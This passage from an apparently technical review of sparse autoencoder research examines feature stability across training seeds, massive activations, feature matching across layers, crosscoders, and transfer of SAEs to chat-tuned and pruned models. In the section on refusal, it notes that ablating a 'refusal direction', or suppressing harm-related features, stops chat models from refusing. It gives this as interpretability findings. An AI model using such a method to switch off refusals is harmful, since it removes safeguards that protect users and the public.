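Even if activations don't determine individual features, the unstable features may together cover the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by estimating how many dimensions the stable and unstable groups each effectively spread over. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the estimate was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also accounted for most of the unstable group in other runs.

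Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because any subspace with 500 of 768 dimensions contains about 65% of a random direction's squared length. In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to an SAE trained with another seed. It did about as well on that SAE as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of around 0.7, while labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. The unstable features of different runs therefore lie in similar parts of the space.

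They then built a synthetic dataset to see whether crowding in a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. TopK SAEs found the 80 general features in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs learned directions that covered the plane.

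Gerasimov and colleagues take this as support for the non-uniqueness view, but the synthetic result fits at least as well with the view that training misses the right features. The 20 directions in the plane were real, and the data still contained some evidence of them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations with a single active unstable feature, subtracted the contribution of the other features, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters, whose centres partly recovered the true directions. The method requires the number of features in advance, so it is no use on a real network. Still, as in the synthetic tests of Nelson and colleagues, the runs disagreed even though a correct set of directions existed. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

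### What an untrained network shows

A feature with no match in a second training run can still have a clear meaning. For example, Paulo and Belrose found one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model that read only an explanation of this feature could predict fairly accurately where it would fire. The feature's counterpart in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to something else. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses some interpretable features.

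A feature can have a good explanation without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed that automatically generated explanations of SAE features can be plausible even when the transformer's weights are random. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text, so a feature may fire on a recognisable word or part of a word.

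Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many explanations again scored well, but few features reappeared across seeds. In the trained network, many features reappeared over a wide range of cosine thresholds for matching them. SAEs with the same design and settings therefore agreed much more when the network had been trained, which is evidence that their dictionaries are not wholly arbitrary. The result also makes reappearance a useful check on features that merely sound meaningful.

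### When the top-ranked features are the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest effect on the network can be less stable than randomly chosen ones, although the masking test suggests that researchers could find stable features by picking them. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds each, and ranked features by how much the next-token loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected in a random 50.

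The same thing happened in seven of the ten models, though not always as strongly. In five of them, only 4% to 13% of the top 50 features had a match in another run. The problem affected only the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 60% of the top 300 features had a match, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, usually at a few token positions such as the first token of a text. Early MLP layers write these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the network's attention. Because the values are so large, PC1 accounted for most of the variance in the activations, about 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

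PC1 is well defined, but an SAE can reconstruct it in many ways. Suppose an activation is 10 times the unit vector v that points along PC1. A single feature pointing along v can reconstruct it with a strength of 10. Two features that lean 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides can also reconstruct it if each has a strength of 10, because each contributes 5 along v and their sideways parts, of length 8.7, cancel. The TopK loss is the same in both cases. Another seed may produce a pair that leans away from v in a direction perpendicular to the first pair's. Each feature in one pair then has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each feature in the other.

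Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles". Each SAE contained 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of these tiles matched across runs. Some SAEs also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

The example also shows why a tile can seem so important. If one of the two features is missing, the reconstruction has 5 along v, half the correct amount, and a sideways part of 8.7 that the missing feature would have cancelled. The sideways part accounts for 75 of the squared error of 100. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. When they removed only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1, the loss rose 88% to 100% as much as it did when they removed the whole feature. The ranking therefore mostly measured how the SAE had balanced its features against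 one another.

Removing features differently can change the ranking considerably. Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another of its nonzero strengths instead of setting it to zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features under this ranking had a match, although the SAEs hadn't changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was only 27.5%, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the whole problem.

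### How PC1 hides reconstruction errors

Massive activations also make the usual reconstruction score misleading. Let w be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The FVU then splits into two parts:

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. It leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but the second term multiplies this by only 0.00112:

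FVU ≈ 0 + 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.00037

The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the variance while missing a third of the variance outside PC1. Even an SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would explain 99.89%. The overall FVU understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or roughly 890 here.

This gives the third view some of its best support, because a single direction dominates the reconstruction loss. PC1 does matter to the network. When Delisle and Tan fixed its value in GPT-2 at the overall average, the next-token loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. But when they used the average for each token position instead, the loss hardly changed. GPT-2 therefore depends on having the massive value at the right position, but the value's exact size in a given text matters little. Braun and colleagues had found much the same in a later layer. In Qwen, however, the loss rose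 from 2.58 to 4.44 even with position averages.

### Testing the explanation with an L1 penalty

In the example, the two tilted features have a total strength of 20, while a single aligned feature needs only 10. An L1 penalty should therefore discourage tiles. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2 and kept the other settings fixed. The share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%, so stability improved with almost no sacrifice in either, unlike in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE types.

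Another test used Gated SAEs, where a separate gate decides whether a feature fires. The usual penalty acts on the gate and does not affect the parameters that set only the feature's strength. In GPT-2, 11% of the top-50 features in these SAEs had a match. Adding a penalty on the strengths raised this to 98%. A smaller penalty gave 89% when it changed only the strength parameters, but 10% when it changed only the encoder weights used for both the gate and the strengths. This suggests that the penalty helps because it limits feature strengths directly.

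These experiments give the clearest support for the non-uniqueness view. Many ways of building PC1 scored equally well under the loss, and a small penalty on total strength was enough to make the runs agree. The penalty raised the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 from about 65 to 1,307 per SAE, rather than simply replacing the tiles with one aligned feature. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match in another run. The penalty may have selected one particular way of using many features, and agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that the network uses the same one.

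The right size for the penalty also isn't obvious. In another GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, the same penalty left only 53 live features and almost none active on a typical token. On Pythia-1.4B, a much larger penalty raised sharing across the whole dictionary from 62% to 93% but more than doubled the error outside PC1, so two SAEs can agree closely even when their description is poor.

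### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan also propose a repair that leaves the sparsity rule unchanged. They measure PC1 on the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. They add that component back when they put the reconstruction into the network. The table shows the percentage of features that had a match in another run, before and after the repair. The last column uses the original SAEs but excludes features partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking.

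| Model | Variance along PC1 | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6 → 44.3 | 5.5 → 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9 → 58.7 | 6.0 → 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2 → 68.0 | 39.5 → 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 → 61.4 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1 → 60.6 | 92.0 → 94.5 | 92.0 |

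In the models where top-ranked features had been less stable than the rest, the repair raised the proportion of the top 50 features shared across training runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It changed little in the Gemma models, which didn't have this problem.

Reconstruction outside PC1 improved in every model, by 34% in Qwen and by 5% or less in the others. At tokens with massive activations, the original SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen had used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1. The repair freed those features for other information. The repaired SAEs also record one extra number per token, the amount of PC1, but most of the improvement remained when Delisle and Tan reduced k to 63 to compensate.

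Dropping partly aligned features from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. In GPT-2, the replacement features had much smaller individual effects, raising the loss by an average of 0.013 instead of 0.097, but they were more useful for changing the network's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. Edits based on the original ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, while those based on the corrected ranking succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. These rates are low, but they suggest that the tiles' large effects were a poor guide to how the network handles grammar.

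The repair did not resolve the disagreement across the whole dictionary. Sharing remained between 44% and 68%, and it fell slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia. There are too few tiles to cause most of the mismatches.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the signal, while Delisle and Tan found that the features with the largest effects are the least stable. Both studies include TopK SAEs on the middle layers of GPT-2, but they differ in several ways.

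| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer | 7 | 6 |
| SAE features | 16,384 | 3,072 |
| Training data | 1 billion tokens of web text | 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, reused about 16 times |
| Inputs | Mean subtracted, then scaled by the standard deviation | Mean subtracted |
| Features removed | Random groups of stable or unstable features | One feature at a time, then ranked |
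| Variance left unexplained | 10.8% | 0.4% overall, 14% outside PC1 |

The two studies seem to contradict each other mostly because one sampled features at random, which shows how features of that kind behave on average, and the other ranked them, which picks out the extremes. They agree about typical features, since Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive relationship between importance and reappearance across the whole dictionary, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19.

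Random groups would also contain few tiles. Halving or doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAEs left the number of tiles at about 65. If the wider SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had the same number, a random group of 100 of their roughly 1,600 unstable features would include about four tiles. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't classify features by their alignment with PC1, so this is an inference. The small number of tiles also can't easily explain why even large groups of unstable features had only modest effects, because those groups would contain dozens of tiles.

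Massive activations may have had less influence in the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues. Their SAEs left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, which is close to the 14% that Delisle and Tan found unexplained outside PC1 and far above the 0.4% they found overall. If PC1 had dominated the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues measured, SAEs of this quality should have explained nearly all the variance.

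Input scaling could be the reason. If Gerasimov and colleagues divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation, the massive coordinates would no longer dominate training, whereas dividing all coordinates by one number would leave PC1's share unchanged. Delisle and Tan's measurements of a GPT-2 SAE released by OpenAI show how much preprocessing can matter. On the original activations, the SAE's error outside PC1 was 10.9 times its overall error, but the ratio was only 1.03 on activations normalised token by token.

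The choice of text and token positions could have a similar effect. Delisle and Tan cut texts off after 128 tokens, so first tokens were fairly common in their data. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, PC1 explained 88% of the variance with 128-token contexts and 33% with 2,049-token contexts. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the ranking raised sharing among the top 50 features from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues would probably have seen fewer unstable features with large effects if they had used longer texts or excluded first tokens. They could test this by ranking the features in their existing SAEs one by one.

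Once PC1 no longer distorted the ranking, the ten most important features in each model were 1.4 to 2.0 times as likely to have a match as features in the dictionary as a whole. This fits the view that features the network relies on should reappear more often. But the comparison doesn't control for how often features fire, so the higher rate may not come entirely from the features' role in the network.

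## Do features carry over from one layer to another?

SAEs from two layers come from different training runs as well as different activations. Paulo and Belrose found that Llama SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared only 30% of their features. Mismatch between layers is therefore evidence about the network only if it exceeds a baseline of this kind.

### What changes between layers

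A layer can write a new direction into the residual stream, cancel an old one, or do both and so move the same information to a different direction. It can also combine two features into one. Activations grow with depth, and their spread changes, because early MLP layers write the massive activations that dominate the first principal component.

Even if a feature's direction persists, an encoder trained at an earlier layer may no longer detect it correctly. Suppose a feature has the direction a = (1, 0), its encoder row is also (1, 0), and it fires when its score exceeds 1. At the first layer, the only other feature is b = (0, 1), which always gives a score of 0. The next layer keeps a unchanged but adds a new feature g = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of 2g gives a score of 1.2, so the old encoder fires even though a is absent. Larger activations cause a similar problem. If all activations double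 in length, a weak trace of a that used to score 0.6 now scores 1.2 and passes the threshold. A TopK encoder without offsets would still select the same features, because doubling wouldn't change their ranking.

Conversely, if a layer replaces the direction a with a perpendicular one every time a occurs, a new SAE may learn a feature that fires on exactly the same tokens as the old one. The two features' strengths would be perfectly correlated, although their directions would have a cosine of 0. Comparing directions and comparing firing patterns can therefore give different results for the same pair of layers.

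### Sharing an SAE between similar layers

In a 2024 paper on layer-wise transfer learning, Ghilardi, Belotti, Molinari and Lim reused SAEs from one layer at another. Transfer worked both forwards, to later layers, and backwards, to earlier ones, but reconstruction became worse as the layers got further apart. Successful transfer shows that one layer's dictionary is a useful starting point for another's, but not that the features stayed the same, because further training can change them. Persistent directions also can't fully explain the backward result, since a later layer's SAE may contain features that the network hasn't yet computed at the earlier layer.

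The next step was to train one SAE on several layers at once, as Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) did in *Group-SAE*. They measured how similar two layers are by the average angle between their activations on the same token:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity)

A distance of 0 means the activations point the same way, and 0.5 means they are perpendicular. The method starts with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their most distant members. To choose the number of groups, the researchers took the largest distance within each group and averaged these over the groups. They then used the fewest groups that kept this average below 0.2, an angle of 36 degrees.

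The experiments used three Pythia models and TopK SAEs with 128 active features. Each SAE was trained on 1 billion activations, whether it covered one layer or several. The final layer had its own SAE and wasn't included in the groups. The table compares the Group-SAEs with smaller SAEs, one per layer, that took the same total compute to train. The loss columns give the percentage increase in the network's next-token loss.

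| Model | Layers grouped | Groups | Compute saved | FVU, grouped | FVU, smaller SAEs | Loss, grouped | Loss, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Full-size SAEs for every layer did slightly better, with an FVU about 0.015 lower and a loss increase about 0.6 percentage points lower. Some of that gap may come from the amount of data, since each layer in a group of four supplied only about 250 million of the 1 billion activations. Automatically generated explanations were about as accurate for grouped SAEs as for single-layer ones.

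The groups were small, however, with no more than four layers in each, and all but one in Pythia-160M were pairs. Performance fell faster once the average distance rose above 0.2, and it was worst when one SAE covered all the grouped layers. This is unsurprising, because activations from the two most distant layers were 81 to 86 degrees apart, depending on the model. Which layers were grouped together mattered less than how many were in each group. Groups of nearly equal length, chosen without measuring angles, had an FVU only 0.006 or 0.007 higher than groups chosen by angle, and on Pythia-160M they increased the network's loss less.

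An SAE can reconstruct a group of layers well even if some of its features don't work at every layer. An SAE with 12,288 features, for example, could use some of them for one layer and others for the next. Ghilardi and colleagues found that features usually fired most at one layer of their group but also fired at neighbouring layers. However, they added up the firing over a million tokens, so their result doesn't show whether a feature stays active through several layers on the same token.

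### One token or many

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They used TopK with 32 active features. Because the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

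To test this, they calculated the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the feature's strength there. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Over both tokens, the average layer is 6 and the variance is 9. On each token alone, the variance is 0 because the feature never persists from one layer to the other.

Many features tended to be active at different layers for different tokens, but mostly at one layer for any single token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer where a typical feature was active was 54% to 88% of the variance over all features, where 0% would mean that each feature was active at only one layer. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's own total. In heatmaps for one prompt, most features were active at just one layer.

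These percentages are still consistent with features that persist for a few layers. In a network with 12 layers, a feature equally active at every layer has a variance of about 12, while one equally active at three neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.67, or about 6% of that. Features that last for three or four layers could therefore produce a result near the top of the range, but not near the bottom.

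In larger Pythia models, activations at neighbouring layers were more similar, and features tended to be spread over more layers when Lawson and colleagues combined many tokens. Each layer of a large network apparently changes the residual stream less.

They also used the tuned lens to test whether features switch off because the network gradually changes the coordinates it uses. The lens is a learned linear map, with an offset, that converts each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. If a change of coordinates were the main problem, applying the lens before the SAE should have kept features active over many more layers. Features spread over more layers on single tokens, but their spread across layers measured over many tokens fell to about 40%, and the overall pattern was similar. The test isn't conclusive, because the lens is trained to predict the network's output and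 may not line up individual features.

A feature could also seem to end early because the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer. A feature that ranks 30th at one layer can drop out at the next because the network has added three stronger ones, even if its direction is still in the residual stream with the same strength. Lawson and colleagues don't separate this effect from real changes in the network.

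### Matching features by when they fire

Another approach is to train a separate SAE on each layer and then look for matching features. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using SAEs with 24,576 features on each layer of GPT-2 Small. They measured how strongly each feature activated on 10 million tokens and counted a feature as carried over if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. A feature related to panic passed this test at six layers in a row.

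More than half of the features in a layer had no counterpart in the next layer, and more than half of the next layer's features had none in the previous one. In later layers the share rose to about 80%. Some of the new features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. For instance, a layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

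A correlation of 0.95 is a demanding threshold, and the GPT-2 comparison has no baseline from SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), such SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.376, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. The GPT-2 comparison used a different measure, so 0.376 can't serve as its baseline, but the result shows that a baseline could be well below 1 and that comparing with a perfect score can mislead.

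Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's SAE had simply missed the features that disappeared. If so, that SAE's reconstruction error should contain the features' directions. They found no sign of this and concluded that the features probably no longer existed, perhaps because they had split or merged.

But the next SAE could also have represented the same direction with other features. In the earlier example of two dictionaries in the plane, an SAE that has learned c and d can reconstruct a with no error, although it has no feature for a. The network hasn't changed anything here. The error test therefore rules out one way an SAE can lose a feature, but it can't distinguish a change in the network from a different choice of dictionary.

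### Matching features by their weights

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches features without running any text through the network. It uses Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest squared difference between the features' weights.

Activations grow across layers, but all decoder directions have length one, which complicates this comparison. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder direction by the feature's JumpReLU threshold and divide its encoder row by the same number. For a feature with a threshold of 2, the decoder vector then has length 2 and the encoder row is half as long as before. The SAE's output stays the same, but the decoder lengths now reflect the scale at which each feature operates, and this improved the matches.

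The researchers used a language model to check whether the descriptions of two paired features meant the same thing. Almost no pairs had matching descriptions in the first layers, and the share that did began to rise after layer 10. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers.

The early failures came partly from the SAEs' sparsity settings. The standard Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 have an average L0 of 141, 59 and 125, while those for layers 5 to 24 all have one between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues replaced these SAEs with ones whose L0 changed less from layer to layer, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations significantly better. The network had not changed, so differences between the SAEs had caused some of the apparent change between layers.

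They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded an activation with one layer's SAE, moved each feature's strength to the matching feature in the next layer's SAE, and decoded the result with that second SAE. After layer 10 this did little damage to the network's predictions. But passing on the first SAE's reconstruction, with no matching, did about as well in those layers and better in earlier ones. The result is therefore better evidence of how similar neighbouring activations are than of how good the matches are.

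Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues extended this work in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) by tracing where each feature comes from. They compared a feature's direction with the SAE features in the previous residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and MLP. If its closest match in the previous residual stream was also active, they took the feature to have been carried over. If only a match in the MLP output was active, the MLP had probably created it. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern of feature origins was unclear in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. After layer 15, more features were carried over, and after layer 18 the MLPs created fewer.

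They tested the links by removing an earlier feature and checking whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, although for MLP and attention features the choice made little difference. This is better evidence of a link than similar directions alone, because it shows that the later feature depends on the earlier one.

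In GPT-2, the share of features without a counterpart rose in later layers, whereas in Gemma more features carried over. The models may differ, but so do the criteria for a match. Laptev and colleagues require only that the closest match be active on the same token, which is much easier to satisfy than a correlation of 0.95.

### The problem of a shared seed

The Gemma Scope SAEs used in both Gemma studies may all have started from the same random seed. This isn't established, but a shared seed would affect the results of both studies, because feature 12 at one layer would begin with the same direction as feature 12 at the next. Suppose that after training each feature still has a cosine of 0.85 with that starting direction, and that they have otherwise moved in unrelated ways. Their cosine with each other would then be about 0.85² = 0.72, enough to count as a match under the usual threshold.

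A shared start could also have a less direct effect, by leading training towards similar dictionaries, as Brzozowski and Chung argue it did for archetypal SAEs. That would help someone follow features through the network, because it removes some of the random variation, but it would also make the matches weaker evidence that the activations determine the features.

One result from Balagansky and colleagues suggests that the direct effect is limited. When they paired features by number instead of searching for the best match, the weights differed greatly. This is an average, so a minority of features could still have stayed close to a shared starting point. An easy check would be to count how many features in the best pairing between two Gemma Scope SAEs have a partner with the same number. A random one-to-one pairing would contain one such pair on average, regardless of the number of features,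 so finding hundreds would mean that the shared start was responsible for many of the matches.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders avoid matching altogether, because each feature covers several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced them in 2024. For L layers, a crosscoder computes

z = σ(U(1)x(1) + … + U(L)x(L) + b)

x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)z + c(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ. Each feature has one strength but a separate encoder row and decoder direction for every layer, so it can represent the same information even when that information's direction changes between layers. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the layers.

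Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that crosscoders make little use of this ability. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token on average, on eight middle layers of four language models. Earlier researchers had looked at the lengths of a feature's decoder directions, which are similar across layers. Demou and colleagues instead set the input from one layer to zero and measured how much each feature's strength changed. If S(ℓ) is the average relative change for layer ℓ, a feature's functional coherence is

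(S(1) + … + S(L)) / (the largest S(ℓ))

The score is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. Suppose removing layer 5 changes a feature's strength by 80%, removing layer 6 changes it by 40%, and removing any other layer changes it by 5%. The score is then (0.8 + 0.4 + 6 × 0.05) / 0.8, or about 1.9. The average score in Pythia-410M was about 2, but the same ratio calculated from decoder lengths was above 7. Features with low scores tended to detect digits or punctuation, and those with high scores responded to concepts such as US states and cities.

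The score measures which inputs the encoder relies on, so a low score doesn't mean that the information exists at only one or two layers. If the network carries a direction unchanged through all eight layers, a crosscoder can read it at the first and reconstruct it correctly at every one, and reading it again at the other seven would add nothing. The decoder directions at those other layers are long, as we would expect if the information persisted.

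### Linking the layers of a crosscoder

Demou and colleagues propose two changes. The first links a feature's weights at different layers, which are independent in a standard crosscoder. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight for dimension j, feature i and layer ℓ is

W(j,1)U(i,1)V(ℓ,1) + … + W(j,R)U(i,R)V(ℓ,R)

The three tables W, U and V describe dimensions, features and layers. All features share the R layer patterns in V, so training on one layer also affects the weights for the others. The main experiments use a more flexible version with the same number of parameters as a standard crosscoder.

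The second change, masking, sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% during training, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one input (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%), so a feature that depends on a single layer sometimes fails.

The table shows how well the best single feature could classify texts, as an average F1 score in percent over six tasks.

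| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Linked weights | Linked weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions also had roughly 25% to 50% less squared error than the standard crosscoder. A language model classified 1,195 to 3,319 features in each crosscoder with masking as representing a concept, compared with 128 to 405 in each standard one.

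Linking the weights produced the largest gains in classification but left functional coherence at about 2. Masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered the F1 scores by 5 to 9 points. The most useful features for classification therefore came from crosscoders that still relied on about two layers, which makes it doubtful that this reliance was the main fault. The coherence test also favours masking, because the test sets one layer to zero, as masking does during training. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so the differences may partly depend on the seed.

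### The network's share of the mismatch

Most of the mismatch between neighbouring layers probably comes from the SAEs, and the crosscoder results are strong evidence for this. A crosscoder with linked weights and 64 active features reconstructed eight layers about as well as a single-layer SAE reconstructed one. In GPT-2, the average cosine between activations and reconstructions was 0.968 for the crosscoder and 0.962 for the SAE. In Gemma, it was 0.923 and 0.922. Explained variance was also similar, but a dominant PC1 can inflate that measure. If more than half of the network's features really disappeared at each layer, as the matches in GPT-2 suggest, 64 features could hardly have been enough for all eight layers.

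Directions seem to last over fewer layers than information does. A crosscoder can give a feature a new direction at each layer, but Group-SAEs and multi-layer SAEs can't, and their features worked well over only a few neighbouring layers. The matches in Gemma also faded after about five layers. Over longer distances, much of the change must come from the network itself, since activations from the most distant layers are almost perpendicular. The crosscoder evidence covers only middle layers, so it can't show whether information lasts as long near the input, where matching worked worst.

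Dividing the mismatch more exactly between retraining and the change in activations would require at least two SAEs with different seeds at each of two layers, all with the same width and L0. If SAEs from the same layer shared 60% of their features and SAEs from different layers shared 50%, retraining would account for 40 of the 50 percentage points of mismatch and the change in activations for the other 10. None of these layer comparisons includes a same-layer baseline.

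## Do features carry over to new data and altered models?

When SAEs from two layers disagree, the cause may be differences between their training runs. Running an existing SAE on an altered network or unfamiliar text rules out that explanation for a failure, because the dictionary stays fixed. Reusing SAEs also avoids the expense of training new ones for every version of a model. Developers fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions, and they may delete some of the model's weights to make it cheaper to run.

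### Base models and their chat versions

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that two 2024 studies, one by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues and the other by the Gemma Scope team, found that SAEs trained on a base model transfer well to its chat version. Yeo and colleagues checked this for Gemma 2 2B by fine-tuning copies of the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 12 to 16 on real chat conversations and comparing them with the originals. The table gives the loss increases averaged over the five layers and the range of the loss recovered.

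| Text | Original loss | Increase, base SAEs | Increase, chat-tuned SAEs | Recovered, base SAEs | Recovered, chat-tuned SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a large mixed text collection | 2.859 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 96–99% | 96–99% |
| The chat model's answers to instructions | 0.299 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 98–99% | 100% |

The two sets of SAEs score almost equally well on loss recovered, but the base SAEs raised the loss on the chat model's own answers about five times as much as the chat-tuned SAEs did. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their purposes because they search for features in the prompts, not the answers.

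They also tested the refusal direction, which they found by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations is a very effective way to stop the model from refusing. The base SAE's reconstruction of the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, and the chat-tuned SAE's had 0.98. About 26% of the squared length of the base SAE's reconstruction was therefore perpendicular to the original direction, compared with 4% for the chat-tuned SAE.

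Still, features learned from the base model can strongly affect the chat model. Yeo and colleagues suppressed base-SAE features related to harmful topics and measured the probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot help". This probability fell by 0.71 on average in Gemma and by 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for randomly chosen features. A feature can evidently remain useful for intervening on a network even if the whole dictionary describes that network imperfectly.

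The chat-tuned SAEs had extra training and were trained on different text, so their advantage may not come from changes in the network. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *DLM-Scope*. They used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one TopK SAE on the base version and another on the instruction-tuned version, with identical settings, and inserted both into the tuned version.

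At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest that Wang and colleagues tested, the base SAE raised the loss more than the other SAE and did much worse when the model was answering instructions. They conclude that the base SAE lacked directions that tuning had made important at that layer. They compared losses and reconstructions, not individual features, so the results for the other layers don't show that each feature kept its meaning.

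Yeo and colleagues found that chat tuning noticeably improved SAEs in Gemma even at middle layers, where Wang and colleagues found almost no difference in another model. This is probably because Wang and colleagues trained both of their SAEs on the same general text, whereas Yeo and colleagues switched to chat conversations. If so, the text used to train an SAE can matter more at these layers than which version of the network supplies the activations. The comparison is tentative because the two models are very different.

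### Pruned networks and larger networks

Deleting half of a network's weights may also damage an SAE less than one might expect. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with WANDA, which scores each weight by its absolute size times the typical size of its input, then sets the lowest-scoring half to zero.

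At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, while an SAE trained on the pruned network explained 88.3%. For the attention output, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%. But in the residual stream, the original SAE preserved the network's predictions better, raising the next-token loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while the retrained SAE raised it to 3.297.

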